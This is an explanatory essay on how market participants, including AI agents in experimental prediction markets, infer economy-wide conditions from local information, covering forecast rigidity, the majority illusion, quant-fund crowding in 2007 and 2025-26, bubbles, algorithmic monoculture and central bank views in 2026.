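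According to the formula, prices should reveal more if AI makes research cheaper. But programs may also make research less profitable if they can detect an informed trader's orders and copy them within milliseconds. Findings so far are mixed. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites studies in which algorithmic trading helped prices absorb information, and others in which abundant data made prices more informative. It also cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can lead traders to gather less information.

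### When trading pools what traders already know

Participants often get private information for free while doing business, as with the seller who hears that a factory will close. Ostrovsky (2012) proved that trading will pool such information if the traders are rational and the security they trade is what he calls separable. In every equilibrium, the price approaches the value that someone with all the traders' information would give the security. This is true even if the traders think ahead and try to hide what they know.

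A security is not separable if the traders can all be content with the same wrong price. Suppose two traders each see a different coin toss, and a security pays £1 if the coins match. Together they know whether the coins match, but each alone thinks the chance of a match is a half, whatever it sees. If the price is 50p, neither wants to buy or sell, and neither can learn anything from the other's inaction.

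Now suppose the security pays £1 only if both coins are heads. A trader who sees tails knows that it is worthless and will sell at any price above zero, while a trader who sees heads will value it at 50p. Each trader's orders therefore reveal its coin, so this security is separable. A security whose value is the sum of what the traders have seen is also separable. The three firms that sold 30, 50 and 20 garlic presses could in principle discover the total of 100 by betting on it, without showing each other their sales records.

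Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that this guarantee is fragile, because a small change in what the traders privately know can make a separable security non-separable. Their remedy is to let traders buy more information during trading. As that information gets cheaper, trading in nearly all securities comes to pool the traders' knowledge, whatever they knew at the start. In the matching-coins example, it would be enough for one trader to pay to see the other coin.

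People can already bet on some aggregates. Galanis, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found that prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market, were at least about as accurate as professional forecasts of official inflation and output figures. A garlic-press seller can look these prices up for free and get a good estimate of next month's inflation figure, but not the reasons behind it.

### Can AI agents learn from each other's trades?

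Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that traders can infer what others know from their trades. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this. In January 2026 he ran 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three agents, on questions such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Each answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country were high. Each agent knew only some of these facts, but together they knew enough to settle the question. The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell.

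All four versions of the task used separable securities, so perfectly rational agents would have reached the right price in every one. They differed in how much the agents had to infer:

- In the easy version, the answer was Yes if at least two of the three facts were Yes, and all three were. The first agent knows that one fact is Yes, so it should move the price to 0.75. If its fact had been No, it would have chosen 0.25. The second agent can therefore tell what the first one saw, add its own Yes, and move the price to 1.
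- In the medium version, the answer was Yes only if all three facts were, and the third agent's fact was No. That agent can settle the question without thinking about the others at all.
- In the hard version, the rule was the same but all three facts were Yes. The third agent has to infer both of the other facts from the earlier prices.
- In the very hard version, each agent knew the other two agents' facts but not its own. The answer was Yes if exactly two facts were Yes, and in truth all three were.

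The last version is based on a well-known puzzle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. The first agent sees two Yeses and can't tell whether there are two or three, so it sets the price at 0.5. This shows the others that it did not see two Noes, because then it would have set the price at 0. The second agent also sees two Yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third agent's fact had been No, the second agent could have worked out the answer and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price did not move, the third agent should conclude that its own fact is Yes and the answer is No.

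In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the right answer of almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5, the same as chance, in the very hard version. The agents could describe the hat puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but their written reasoning suggests that none of them recognised it in the market.

More rounds of trading made no clear difference, and neither did letting the agents post public comments. Three honest agents could have solved the whole problem by stating what they knew in the comments. But the agents tended to withhold information, and their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for their private notes.

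These agents ran on eight mostly small or cheap models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models available. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price, for these newer models and for the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of AI ability.

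| Teams | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four highest-scoring teams, January | 66.0% | 86.8% | 43.8% | 22.2% |
| Stronger models, April | 80.6% | 100% | 51.4% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better in every version except the very hard one, though even there they made fewer bad mistakes than the January teams as a whole. The share of very hard markets ending within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, while the share ending close to 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. This is safer for the agents but doesn't help someone trying to learn from the price, because a price of 0.5 could mean either that nobody has relevant information or that the traders collectively know the answer but have failed to combine their information.

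Models released since April may do better. Training a model for this kind of reasoning also makes it easier, but Galanis did not try that.

People find such inferences hard too. Galanis cites Kneeland's 2015 experiments, in which an estimated 93% of people chose rationally themselves, but only 22% reasoned correctly through four levels of what others think about what others think. He also cites Page and Siemroth (2021), who analysed 664 experimental markets with human traders from five earlier studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the traders' private information. These markets were different from Galanis's, so the figures can't show whether people or AI agents are better at pooling what they know. They do suggest that, whether the traders are people or AI agents, a participant should not assume that a market price reflects everything the others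 know.

### What participants can learn from their own profits

A participant also sees how much money it makes. In Galanis's markets, an agent's profit depended largely on how it compared with the others and on when it traded. Profit rose with the agent's own score on the index of AI ability and fell with its group's average score. Agents that traded third gained about £20 on average, while those that traded first lost £58 and those that traded second lost £100.

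Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this relationship more exactly, using agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and the criteria for success before running the experiment to rule out adjusting them afterwards. The agents each had different information about three hidden coin tosses and bet on the outcome. All bets went into a pool, and those who bet on the right outcome shared it in proportion to their bets.

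If agent $a$ bets a share $b_a$ of its wealth on the outcome that occurs, and the average share across equally wealthy agents is $B$, its wealth is multiplied by $b_a/B$. The difference between the growth rates of agents 1 and 2 is then

$$\ln\frac{b_1}{B} - \ln\frac{b_2}{B} = \ln b_1 - \ln b_2$$

$B$ contains everything about the other bettors, and it cancels. If both agents judge probabilities correctly and bet accordingly, the average difference equals the difference in how much information they have. This follows from the mathematics, so Qian tested whether the model's stated probabilities were good enough for this equality to hold. They were, with a largest error of 0.046 nats (learning the result of one fair coin toss is worth 0.693 nats), just inside the 0.05 limit Qian had set in advance.

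Small, persistent differences in information can lead to large differences in wealth. In one test, three agents observed the same coin for 40 rounds. One always saw it correctly, while the other two saw the wrong side 10% and 25% of the time. In at least four of the five runs, the agent with perfect information ended up with nearly all the money. In theory, its wealth relative to that of the agent with the 10% error rate should grow by about 38% per round, or more than 400,000-fold over 40 rounds.

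An agent in this position can infer from its losses that somebody probably knows more than it does, but not what they know. Even the first inference is uncertain, because in another test two agents that received identical information ended up with different wealth, contrary to Qian's prediction.

Qian also gave the agents a version of the matching-coins problem, in which each agent's information was useless alone but the two pieces together determined the answer. When Qian showed both pieces to a single agent, it worked out how to combine them and achieved about 90% of the possible gain, so Opus 4.8 was capable of the reasoning. Two separate agents would have had no basis for trading, and neither could have told from its own information that it held half of the answer.

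In a further experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row. Each agent saw what every position paid and where its neighbours were. The payments were a reward that peaked at position 12, a bonus for choosing position 0, and a small amount for being in the same place as others. The agents bunched together in all 72 runs, although Qian had expected them to stay spread out and shift gradually as the payments changed. When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all of them settled at position 0. When the two were similar, the group could end up at position 0 or position 12, and runs with identical rules ended differently. An agent in such a run could know every payment exactly and still be unable to predict where the group would go.

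## How do people and firms guess at the whole from their own corner?

Like Lucas's imaginary sellers, real people and firms judge the economy partly by what happens near them. To show this, researchers need to know both what people believe about the economy and what they have seen of it. Few surveys record both, but one of French manufacturers and one of American shoppers do.

### What firms infer from their own industry

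France's statistical office has surveyed manufacturers with 20 or more employees every quarter since 1992, and about 2,500 reply each time. One question asks whether prices in the whole economy will rise, fall or stay the same over the next three months. Andrade, Coibion and colleagues, in *No Firm Is an Island?*, coded the answers as 1, −1 and 0. They then estimated how the answers respond to inflation in the economy as a whole, $\pi^{agg}$, and in the firm's own industry, $\pi^{ind}$, using more than 150 narrowly defined industries. In simplified form, the regression is

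$$\text{belief} = \alpha + \beta\,\pi^{agg} + \gamma\,\pi^{ind} + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms include output growth and past inflation. Because the regression already controls for general inflation, $\gamma$ measures the response to price changes specific to the industry. If a firm knew conditions across the economy, it would ignore those changes when asked about the whole economy, and $\gamma$ would be zero. $\gamma$ would be positive for a firm on one of Lucas's islands, which would interpret them partly as signs of economy-wide changes.

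Inflation in a firm's own industry had a positive effect on its beliefs about the whole economy, and the effect kept building for several quarters. Averaged over industries and over horizons of up to three years, the response was 0.078 to industry inflation and 0.281 to general inflation. The size of each response is hard to interpret on its own because firms answered only "up", "down" or "the same". But the ratio suggests that a point of industry inflation moved a firm's view of the whole economy about a quarter as much as a point of general inflation did.

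The firms might have had good reason to judge general inflation by prices in their own industry if those prices gave early warning of prices elsewhere. A rise in steel prices, for example, eventually raises the price of cars. Andrade and colleagues found that inflation in about a quarter of the industries helped predict general inflation one quarter ahead, but leaving those industries out hardly changed the result. They also tested whether a firm's beliefs responded to inflation in an unrelated industry and found no effect.

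These results contradict the assumption that firms know the state of the whole economy, but they don't show that firms reason badly. A firm that lacks the economy-wide figure should give its own industry some weight. Doing so may also help explain why firms disagree about inflation much more than professional forecasters do, since firms in different industries extrapolate from different prices.

### What shoppers infer from their groceries

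*Exposure to Grocery Prices and Inflation Expectations* (D'Acunto, Malmendier and colleagues, 2021) uses 59,126 survey responses from Americans in households that record their purchases for a market research company by scanning barcodes. In June 2015 and June 2016, the researchers asked members of these households what inflation they expected over the next 12 months. They also calculated how much prices had risen in each household's shopping basket over the previous year.

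People whose groceries had gone up more in price expected higher inflation. When the researchers sorted respondents into eight equal groups by grocery inflation, the highest group expected, on average, 0.5 percentage points more inflation than the lowest. The gap grew to 0.7 points when the researchers weighted each good by how often the household bought it instead of by how much the household spent on it. These differences are fairly large, given that actual inflation was around 1% at the time.

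Price rises affected households' expectations, but price falls did not. The prices of goods that a household had stopped buying also had no effect, even when the shop still sold them.

People gave their own grocery prices a small weight when estimating inflation, which may have been sensible. Households whose grocery inflation was one standard deviation higher, or about 7 points, expected inflation to be 0.17 points higher on average, which implies a weight of about 0.024. Lucas's signal-extraction formula gives a similar weight, 1/(1 + 49) or 0.02, if surprises in general inflation have a standard deviation of 1 point and local ones 7 points. But the formula assumes that people can't look up general inflation, and these shoppers could have found it online. The formula also gives no reason to ignore price falls.

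Grocery prices leave most of the differences in people's inflation expectations unexplained. D'Acunto and colleagues' main regressions account for less than a tenth of the variation, partly because survey answers are noisy and the scanners cover only about a quarter of household spending. Many respondents also badly misjudged recent inflation. The average estimate for the previous 12 months was 4.4%, and a quarter of respondents said 5% or more.

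### Why average forecasts move too slowly

Professional forecasters follow the official figures closely, but their average forecast predictably adjusts too little. Suppose inflation is heading for 4% and three forecasters all expect 2%. Each then makes a private estimate from its own data, and they get 3%, 4% and 5%. Because they know such estimates are unreliable, each moves its forecast only halfway towards its estimate, to 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%. The average forecast rises from 2% to 3%, which is still one percentage point too low.

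Each forecaster was right to be cautious. But the errors in the three private estimates cancel out, so the average could safely have moved all the way to 4%.

In general, let $x$ be the outcome, $F_t$ the average forecast now and $F_{t-1}$ the average forecast last quarter. If each forecaster moves a fraction $G$ of the way towards its private estimate and the errors cancel, then $F_t = F_{t-1} + G(x - F_{t-1})$. Rearranging gives

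$$x - F_t = \frac{1-G}{G}\,(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The left side is the error that remains and the bracket on the right is the latest revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this into a test that needs only published forecasts and outcomes:

$$x - F_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{unpredictable error}$$

If all forecasters had the same full information and used it well, their revisions would not predict their errors, and $\beta_1$ would be zero. A positive $\beta_1$ means the average forecast has moved too little, which economists call information rigidity. For American inflation, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a $\beta_1$ of about 1.2. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to turn out about 1.2 points higher than the new forecast. In the model above, $G$ is then 1/2.2, so forecasters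 closed about 45% of the gap each quarter.

The same coefficient could arise if 55% of forecasters left their old forecasts unchanged each quarter and the rest knew everything. That seems unlikely for professionals, since Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, report that only about 5% of individual forecasts for this measure of inflation stayed the same from one quarter to the next.

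Bordalo and colleagues ran the test on 22 series of American forecasts, covering output, prices, unemployment and interest rates. They tested the average forecasts and individual forecasters' revisions and errors separately. $\beta_1$ was positive in 17 series for the averages but negative in 14 for individuals, which means that individual forecasters mostly revised too much.

| Forecast | $\beta_1$, average forecast | $\beta_1$, individual forecasts |
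|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Growth of nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Individuals can overreact while their average underreacts, because each person responds too strongly to their own news and not at all to other people's. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters typically react about 50% more than they should. In the example, each forecaster would then move three quarters of the way to their private estimate, and the average forecast would rise to 3.5%, which is closer to 4% but still too low.

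Fuhrer, by contrast, found that individuals significantly underreact to new information in two surveys of professional forecasters, one American and one European, and in the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. Bordalo and colleagues also found underreaction for unemployment and short-term interest rates, so whether individuals underreact seems to depend on the variable and the method. It is better established that the average forecast adjusts slowly.

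Anyone with two successive averages can use this pattern to improve on the latest one, even without private data on inflation. But the correction may stop working if forecasters learn to make it themselves.

### When a participant's contacts are not typical

Averaging over several contacts works well if they resemble everybody else, but well-connected people appear on more contact lists than others do. This produces the friendship paradox: on average, people have fewer friends than their friends have. If people have $\langle k \rangle$ contacts on average, with variance $\sigma^2$, a contact picked at random from all the lists has

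$$\frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle} = \langle k \rangle + \frac{\sigma^2}{\langle k \rangle}$$

contacts on average, which exceeds $\langle k \rangle$ unless everyone has the same number.

*The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) showed that this can make something rare look common. Suppose two wholesalers know each other and all eight shops in a market. The shops form four pairs, and each shop knows only its partner and the two wholesalers. Each shop then has three contacts, while each wholesaler has nine.

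Suppose that two of the ten firms have raised their prices.

| Who raised prices | True share | What the shops see | What the wholesalers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wholesalers | 20% | 2 of 3 contacts | 1 of 9 contacts |
| Two shops from different pairs | 20% | 0 or 1 of 3 contacts | 2 of 9 contacts |

If the wholesalers raise their prices, each of the eight shops sees that most of its contacts have raised prices, even though most firms have not. The wholesalers see a smaller share of increases than the true one. If each firm raises its price once more than half its contacts have done so, all the shops will follow, and most firms will then have raised their prices. If two shops had raised their prices instead of the wholesalers, no other firm would follow.

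A shop could reduce the error by giving less weight to well-connected contacts. If it weights each contact by one divided by that contact's number of contacts, its estimate falls from 67% to 40%, which is still twice the true share. Most participants also don't know how many contacts their contacts have.

The illusion can be much larger in big networks. Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which a few had very many contacts, and gave 5% of the people a trait. In the most unequal networks, 60% to 80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts. In a real network of political blogs, a trait held by 20% of the blogs could appear in most of the contacts of 60% or 70% of them. The researchers deliberately gave the trait to well-connected members, so these figures show how misleading a network can be, and the usual error may be much smaller.

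The majority illusion is strongest where well-connected members link mainly to poorly connected ones, as wholesalers do to shops. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) shows that in some networks no distribution of opinions can mislead most members, while in others some distribution can mislead everyone. Telling which kind a network is can be hard even with a complete map of it. According to *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026), deciding whether some distribution of opinions would mislead a given share of members is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. An observer that also knows everyone's opinion can check for the illusion by counting.

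Social media feeds can add a further bias, because people may judge opinion by the number of posts instead of the number of people. Lerman and colleagues cite evidence that the people you follow on Twitter post more often than you do. If a shopkeeper follows ten others, and one complains about rising costs 20 times a day while the other nine each post once about something else, 20 of the 29 posts are about rising costs. A feed that favours popular posts could raise that share further.

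### Telling people the figure

If people guess badly because they lack a number, giving it to them should help. Since 2012, the Bank of Italy has given a random group of firms in its quarterly survey the latest inflation rate before they answer, and has not given it to the rest. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele (2020) found that the figure substantially changed firms' expectations. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices, wanted more credit, and cut employment and investment.

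*Inflation Expectations and Corporate Borrowing Decisions*, a follow-up by Ropele, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, matched the survey to credit records. It found that firms that expected higher inflation paid higher interest rates on average. These firms changed the kinds of loans they took out, but not their total demand for loans.

Households respond too. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber gave information about inflation to randomly chosen members of a group of nearly 20,000 Americans. Telling people the central bank's inflation target moved their expectations about as much as having them read its full policy statement, while a newspaper article about the policy meeting had about half the effect. The effects largely wore off within six months. In a similar experiment in the Netherlands, people who came to expect higher inflation spent less on durable goods such as cars, apparently because they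 also became more pessimistic about their own real incomes.

So a single announcement improves people's understanding of the economy only for a while. The Italian firms received a new figure every quarter, which is closer to what a participant would need.

### Is it rational not to look?

People may have good reason not to follow the inflation rate. Their attention is limited, so they focus on where mistakes would hurt them most, which economists call rational inattention. Suppose that a firm's best price depends equally on general and local changes, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points, and that its losses grow with the square of its pricing error. Ignoring the general changes then adds an average of 4 units to its losses, while ignoring the local ones adds 36. A manager with time to follow only one of them should follow the local changes.

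Firms in New Zealand held widely differing beliefs about inflation even after the central bank had pursued a public inflation target for nearly 25 years, according to the abstract of a survey quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Much of the difference reflected how much each firm stood to gain from collecting information. French firms changed their prices much faster after a shock to their own industry than after a general one.

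Other French results fit less well. Firms in industries with volatile prices extrapolated, if anything, slightly less from those prices to the whole economy than other firms did. Andrade and colleagues had expected them to extrapolate more, because they would watch those prices more closely. Lucas's formula predicts the observed result, since a volatile industry is a poor guide to general inflation.

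The effort of getting information also can't explain why people rely on worse evidence when they already have better evidence. In experiments published in 2017, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia found that people in the United States held weaker prior views about inflation than people in Argentina, where inflation was much higher. Rational inattention predicts this difference. But even people who had just received official statistics still gave considerable weight to their less accurate memories of supermarket prices. An AI assistant can make official figures easier to find, but these experiments suggest that many people would still trust their memories.

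Under rational inattention, a firm may have good reason not to know the inflation rate, and not knowing may cost it little. But when thousands of firms all notice a general change late, their errors are in the same direction and don't cancel out in the total.

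## Why can a participant not tell how many others are doing the same thing?

A firm can look up the inflation rate, but nobody publishes how many participants follow a given strategy. Crowding means that many participants hold the same position or use the same strategy, often without knowing it. Suppose a seller notices that garlic presses rose in price last December and orders extra stock this October. The plan will work only if few others have the same idea, but the seller has to order before anyone else's extra stock appears on the market.

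### Strategies with and without an anchor

In a 2009 lecture, *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, the economist Jeremy Stein explained why crowding is easier to notice in some strategies than in others. Suppose two classes of share in one company pay the same dividends, but one costs £100 and the other £96. Traders can buy the cheap one and bet against the expensive one, and their trades narrow the gap. The known relation between the two prices anchors this strategy, so a latecomer who finds a gap of 50p can see that little profit is left and stay out.

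Other strategies have no such anchor. Momentum traders buy shares that have recently risen, because such rises have tended to continue. Suppose good news raises the value of a company's shares from £100 to £110 each. Only some investors hear the news, and the price rises to £105. Momentum traders see the £5 rise, but not the news, and buy. The price may stop at £107 if few of them buy, or reach £115 and later fall back if many do. In either case, each trader saw the same £5 rise before buying. And because none of them knows that the share is worth £110, they cannot tell from a price of £115 that they have gone too far.

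Borrowing makes this ignorance more dangerous, because the amount a fund can safely borrow depends on how many other funds would sell the same shares when it does, and it can't see that number. Suppose several funds hold the same shares and one of them has to sell. Its sale causes losses that push the other funds past their risk limits, so they all sell, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 0.2%. With 5 funds the price falls by 1%, and with 50 it falls by 10%. A fund that holds £4 of shares for every £1 of its own money loses 4% of its capital in the first case and 40% in the second. A fund that holds only £2 of shares per £1 still loses about 20% if it is one of 50, which is five times what the first fund loses as one of 5.

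The fund can learn little from its past returns about how many others use its strategy. Suppose the strategy earns an average of 1% a month when 5 funds use it and 0.9% when 50 do, with a standard deviation of 2% in both cases. After three years, the standard error of the fund's average monthly return is 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the 0.1-point difference between the two cases. The fund would need over a century of data to tell them apart reliably. If crowding had halved the average return, the fund could detect the drop with about five years of data, but it still wouldn't know that crowding was the cause.

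### August 2007

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. In 2007, a group of them known as quant funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The funds bet about as much on falls as on rises, so a movement of the whole stock market was supposed to have little effect on them.

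In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quant funds suffered record losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of month-to-date losses between 5% and 30%. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Yet American share prices rose on the first two days of the losses.

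Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The position in share $i$ on day $t$ is

$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return on the previous day and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all $N$ shares. The strategy makes money when yesterday's movements partly reverse, as they often do, and loses when they continue. A large fund that sells its holdings over several days pushes the same prices in the same direction each day. Unusual losses in the simulation can therefore be a sign that somebody is selling out.

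The table shows the simulated returns with long and short positions together worth twice the fund's capital, and then eight times its capital.

| August 2007 | Positions of 2 times capital | Positions of 8 times capital | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
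| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The more indebted version lost over a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that held the same positions until Friday evening would have lost only 1.7% over the week, measured by the sum of its daily returns. But many funds had already cut their positions, so they missed part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large quant portfolio was liquidated suddenly, perhaps by a firm that needed cash after losing money on American mortgages. The liquidation lowered the prices of shares that other quant funds owned and raised the prices of those they had shorted. These funds then reduced their positions, which caused further losses. The rebound supports this account, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies, where this kind of trading was profitable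 and large funds could still trade in volume.

The funds kept their models secret from each other, but they had built those models from the same historical data and found the same profitable patterns in it. Many also used risk models from the same few suppliers. Each fund could see some effects of the growing competition. The average daily return of the simulated strategy, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. But calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked could also have lowered returns, so a fund couldn't tell from the decline how many others held its positions.

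Many funds responded to lower returns by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculate that in 2007 the strategy needed positions worth almost nine times its capital to earn what it had earned in 1998 with positions worth twice its capital. Knowing about the crowding might not have stopped this, because a fund that borrows more when its rivals don't earns a higher return and adds only a little to the risk they all share.

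In a second paper also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They found signs that funds had started to sell in July. Their simulations suggest a burst of selling on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also seem to have withdrawn some of their money, which would have made each sale move prices further.

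In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By their second paper, in 2008, they believed that even those directly involved "may not have been fully aware of the broader milieu". A manager who sold on Tuesday knew about that sale, but probably not how many other managers it would force to sell.

Much of this account is inference. The daily returns come from real share prices, but the factor of eight is an estimate of how much funds borrowed, and the simulation represents only one simple strategy. Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller or tell whether it was forced to sell. They consider it possible that the crash began when several managers chose to borrow less as a precaution after the trouble in mortgages, without realising how crowded their strategy was.

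### Has it happened again?

Quant funds have had several smaller episodes of this kind since 2025. In June and July 2025 they lost money steadily while American shares rose by about 8%. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the total loss was 4.2%. Shares that many investors had shorted did unusually well. Among shares with similar characteristics, the correlation of returns fell, as MSCI would expect when funds leave crowded positions. MSCI's explanation is plausible but not established, because it had no data on what the funds held and it sells measures of crowding. Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation at the time, according to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025).

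A faster episode followed that autumn. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) reports that quant funds were down about 1.8% for the month after one of their worst four-day runs in almost two years, as funds rushed out of crowded trades together. They lost money again in the summer of 2026, when their average return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, according to Mackenzie and Cooper in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*.

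In October 2026 the losses spread well beyond quant funds. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs figures for funds that pick shares by judgement, quant funds, and funds that combine many strategies. On three days in 2026, all three groups lost more than 0.8%, which had not happened on any day between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025. One investment manager said much of the industry had "effectively been trading the same underlying theme", namely AI.

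This episode is harder to attribute to crowding than August 2007, because there was also bad news. American inflation had been higher than expected, and AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026) reports growing doubts that spending on AI would pay off soon. Investors who knew nothing about each other's positions might have sold because of this news alone.

Funds now have better information about crowding than they had in 2007. Goldman Sachs lends to many hedge funds and handles their trades, so it can tell clients what funds as a group are buying and selling. MSCI estimates crowding from share prices. However, a bank sees only its own clients, and shares can move together for reasons other than crowding, which can distort estimates based on prices.

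### Why traders may hold on to something they know is overpriced

In August 2007 the funds didn't know how many others held the same positions. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) that not knowing when others noticed the same thing can matter just as much. In their model, traders discover one after another that an asset is overpriced. No single trader can bring the price down, but the price crashes once enough traders have sold. A trader who has just found out doesn't know whether it was among the first or the last.

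Suppose the price rises 2% a month faster than a safe investment, and half of that extra rise is unjustified, so the overpricing grows by one percentage point a month. Traders learn about it at a steady rate over five months, and the price crashes once 60% of them have sold. If everyone sold as soon as they found out, the crash would come after three months, when the asset was overpriced by 3%. A trader who had just found out would face about a one-in-three chance each month of losing 3%, an average loss of 1% a month. Waiting earns an extra 2% a month, so it is better to wait.

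If everyone waits, the crash comes later and is larger. The gain and the risk from waiting balance when each trader sells three months after finding out that the asset is overpriced. At that point, a one-in-three risk per month of losing 6% cancels the 2% gain from staying in. The crash then comes after six months, when the asset is overpriced by 6%. By then everybody has known for at least a month that the price is too high, but they don't know that everybody else knows it too.

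Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that public news can therefore cause a crash even if it contains no new information about the asset, because it gives traders a common moment to sell. There is also some evidence that professionals invest in bubbles and try to sell before the crash. In 2004, Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares during the boom of the late 1990s and had often reduced their holdings of a share before its price collapsed. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't show what the managers believed about each other.

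### When participants share a model

The quant funds arrived at similar positions through separate research. Participants that use the same AI model may reach similar positions more directly, without communicating or even knowing of each other. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They use "monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as many farmers may grow the same variety of wheat.

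In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. They proved that both firms may prefer the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if both used their own judgement. This can happen because a second firm that uses the shared ranking takes the next name on the same list, including the list's mistakes, instead of forming a fresh opinion of everyone who is left.

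Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so none can tell them apart from its own records. An applicant rejected by all ten can't tell whether the employers judged the application separately or all used the same model.

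Later tests suggest that real models share many mistakes, though how many depends on how people build and use the models. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. When the systems shared a general-purpose model, the result depended on how developers had adapted it to the task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

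Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A firm that avoids its rivals' supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects. But they studied answers to test questions, and trading decisions also depend on what each firm already owns and on its goals.

### What central banks said in 2026

Central banks have started to examine whether AI agents might crowd into the same trades. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in April that the Bank's tests would look for herding that could worsen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

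In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents which respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". This was a conjecture about the future, and she also said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, to find out which features of an agent's design make it herd.

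The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) goes a little further, stating that advances in AI are already linking financial firms more closely "through common technologies and providers". However, its clearest example of crowding is of an older kind. Hedge funds are borrowing heavily to follow similar strategies in many countries' government bonds, and the Bank's market contacts suggest that selling by such funds helped push up French borrowing costs. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited.

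The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". It treats this mainly as an operational risk, alongside cyber attacks. If a provider breaks down, all its customers lose the service at once. Breeden's speech describes a different danger, in which the models work as intended and lead many firms to sell at the same time.

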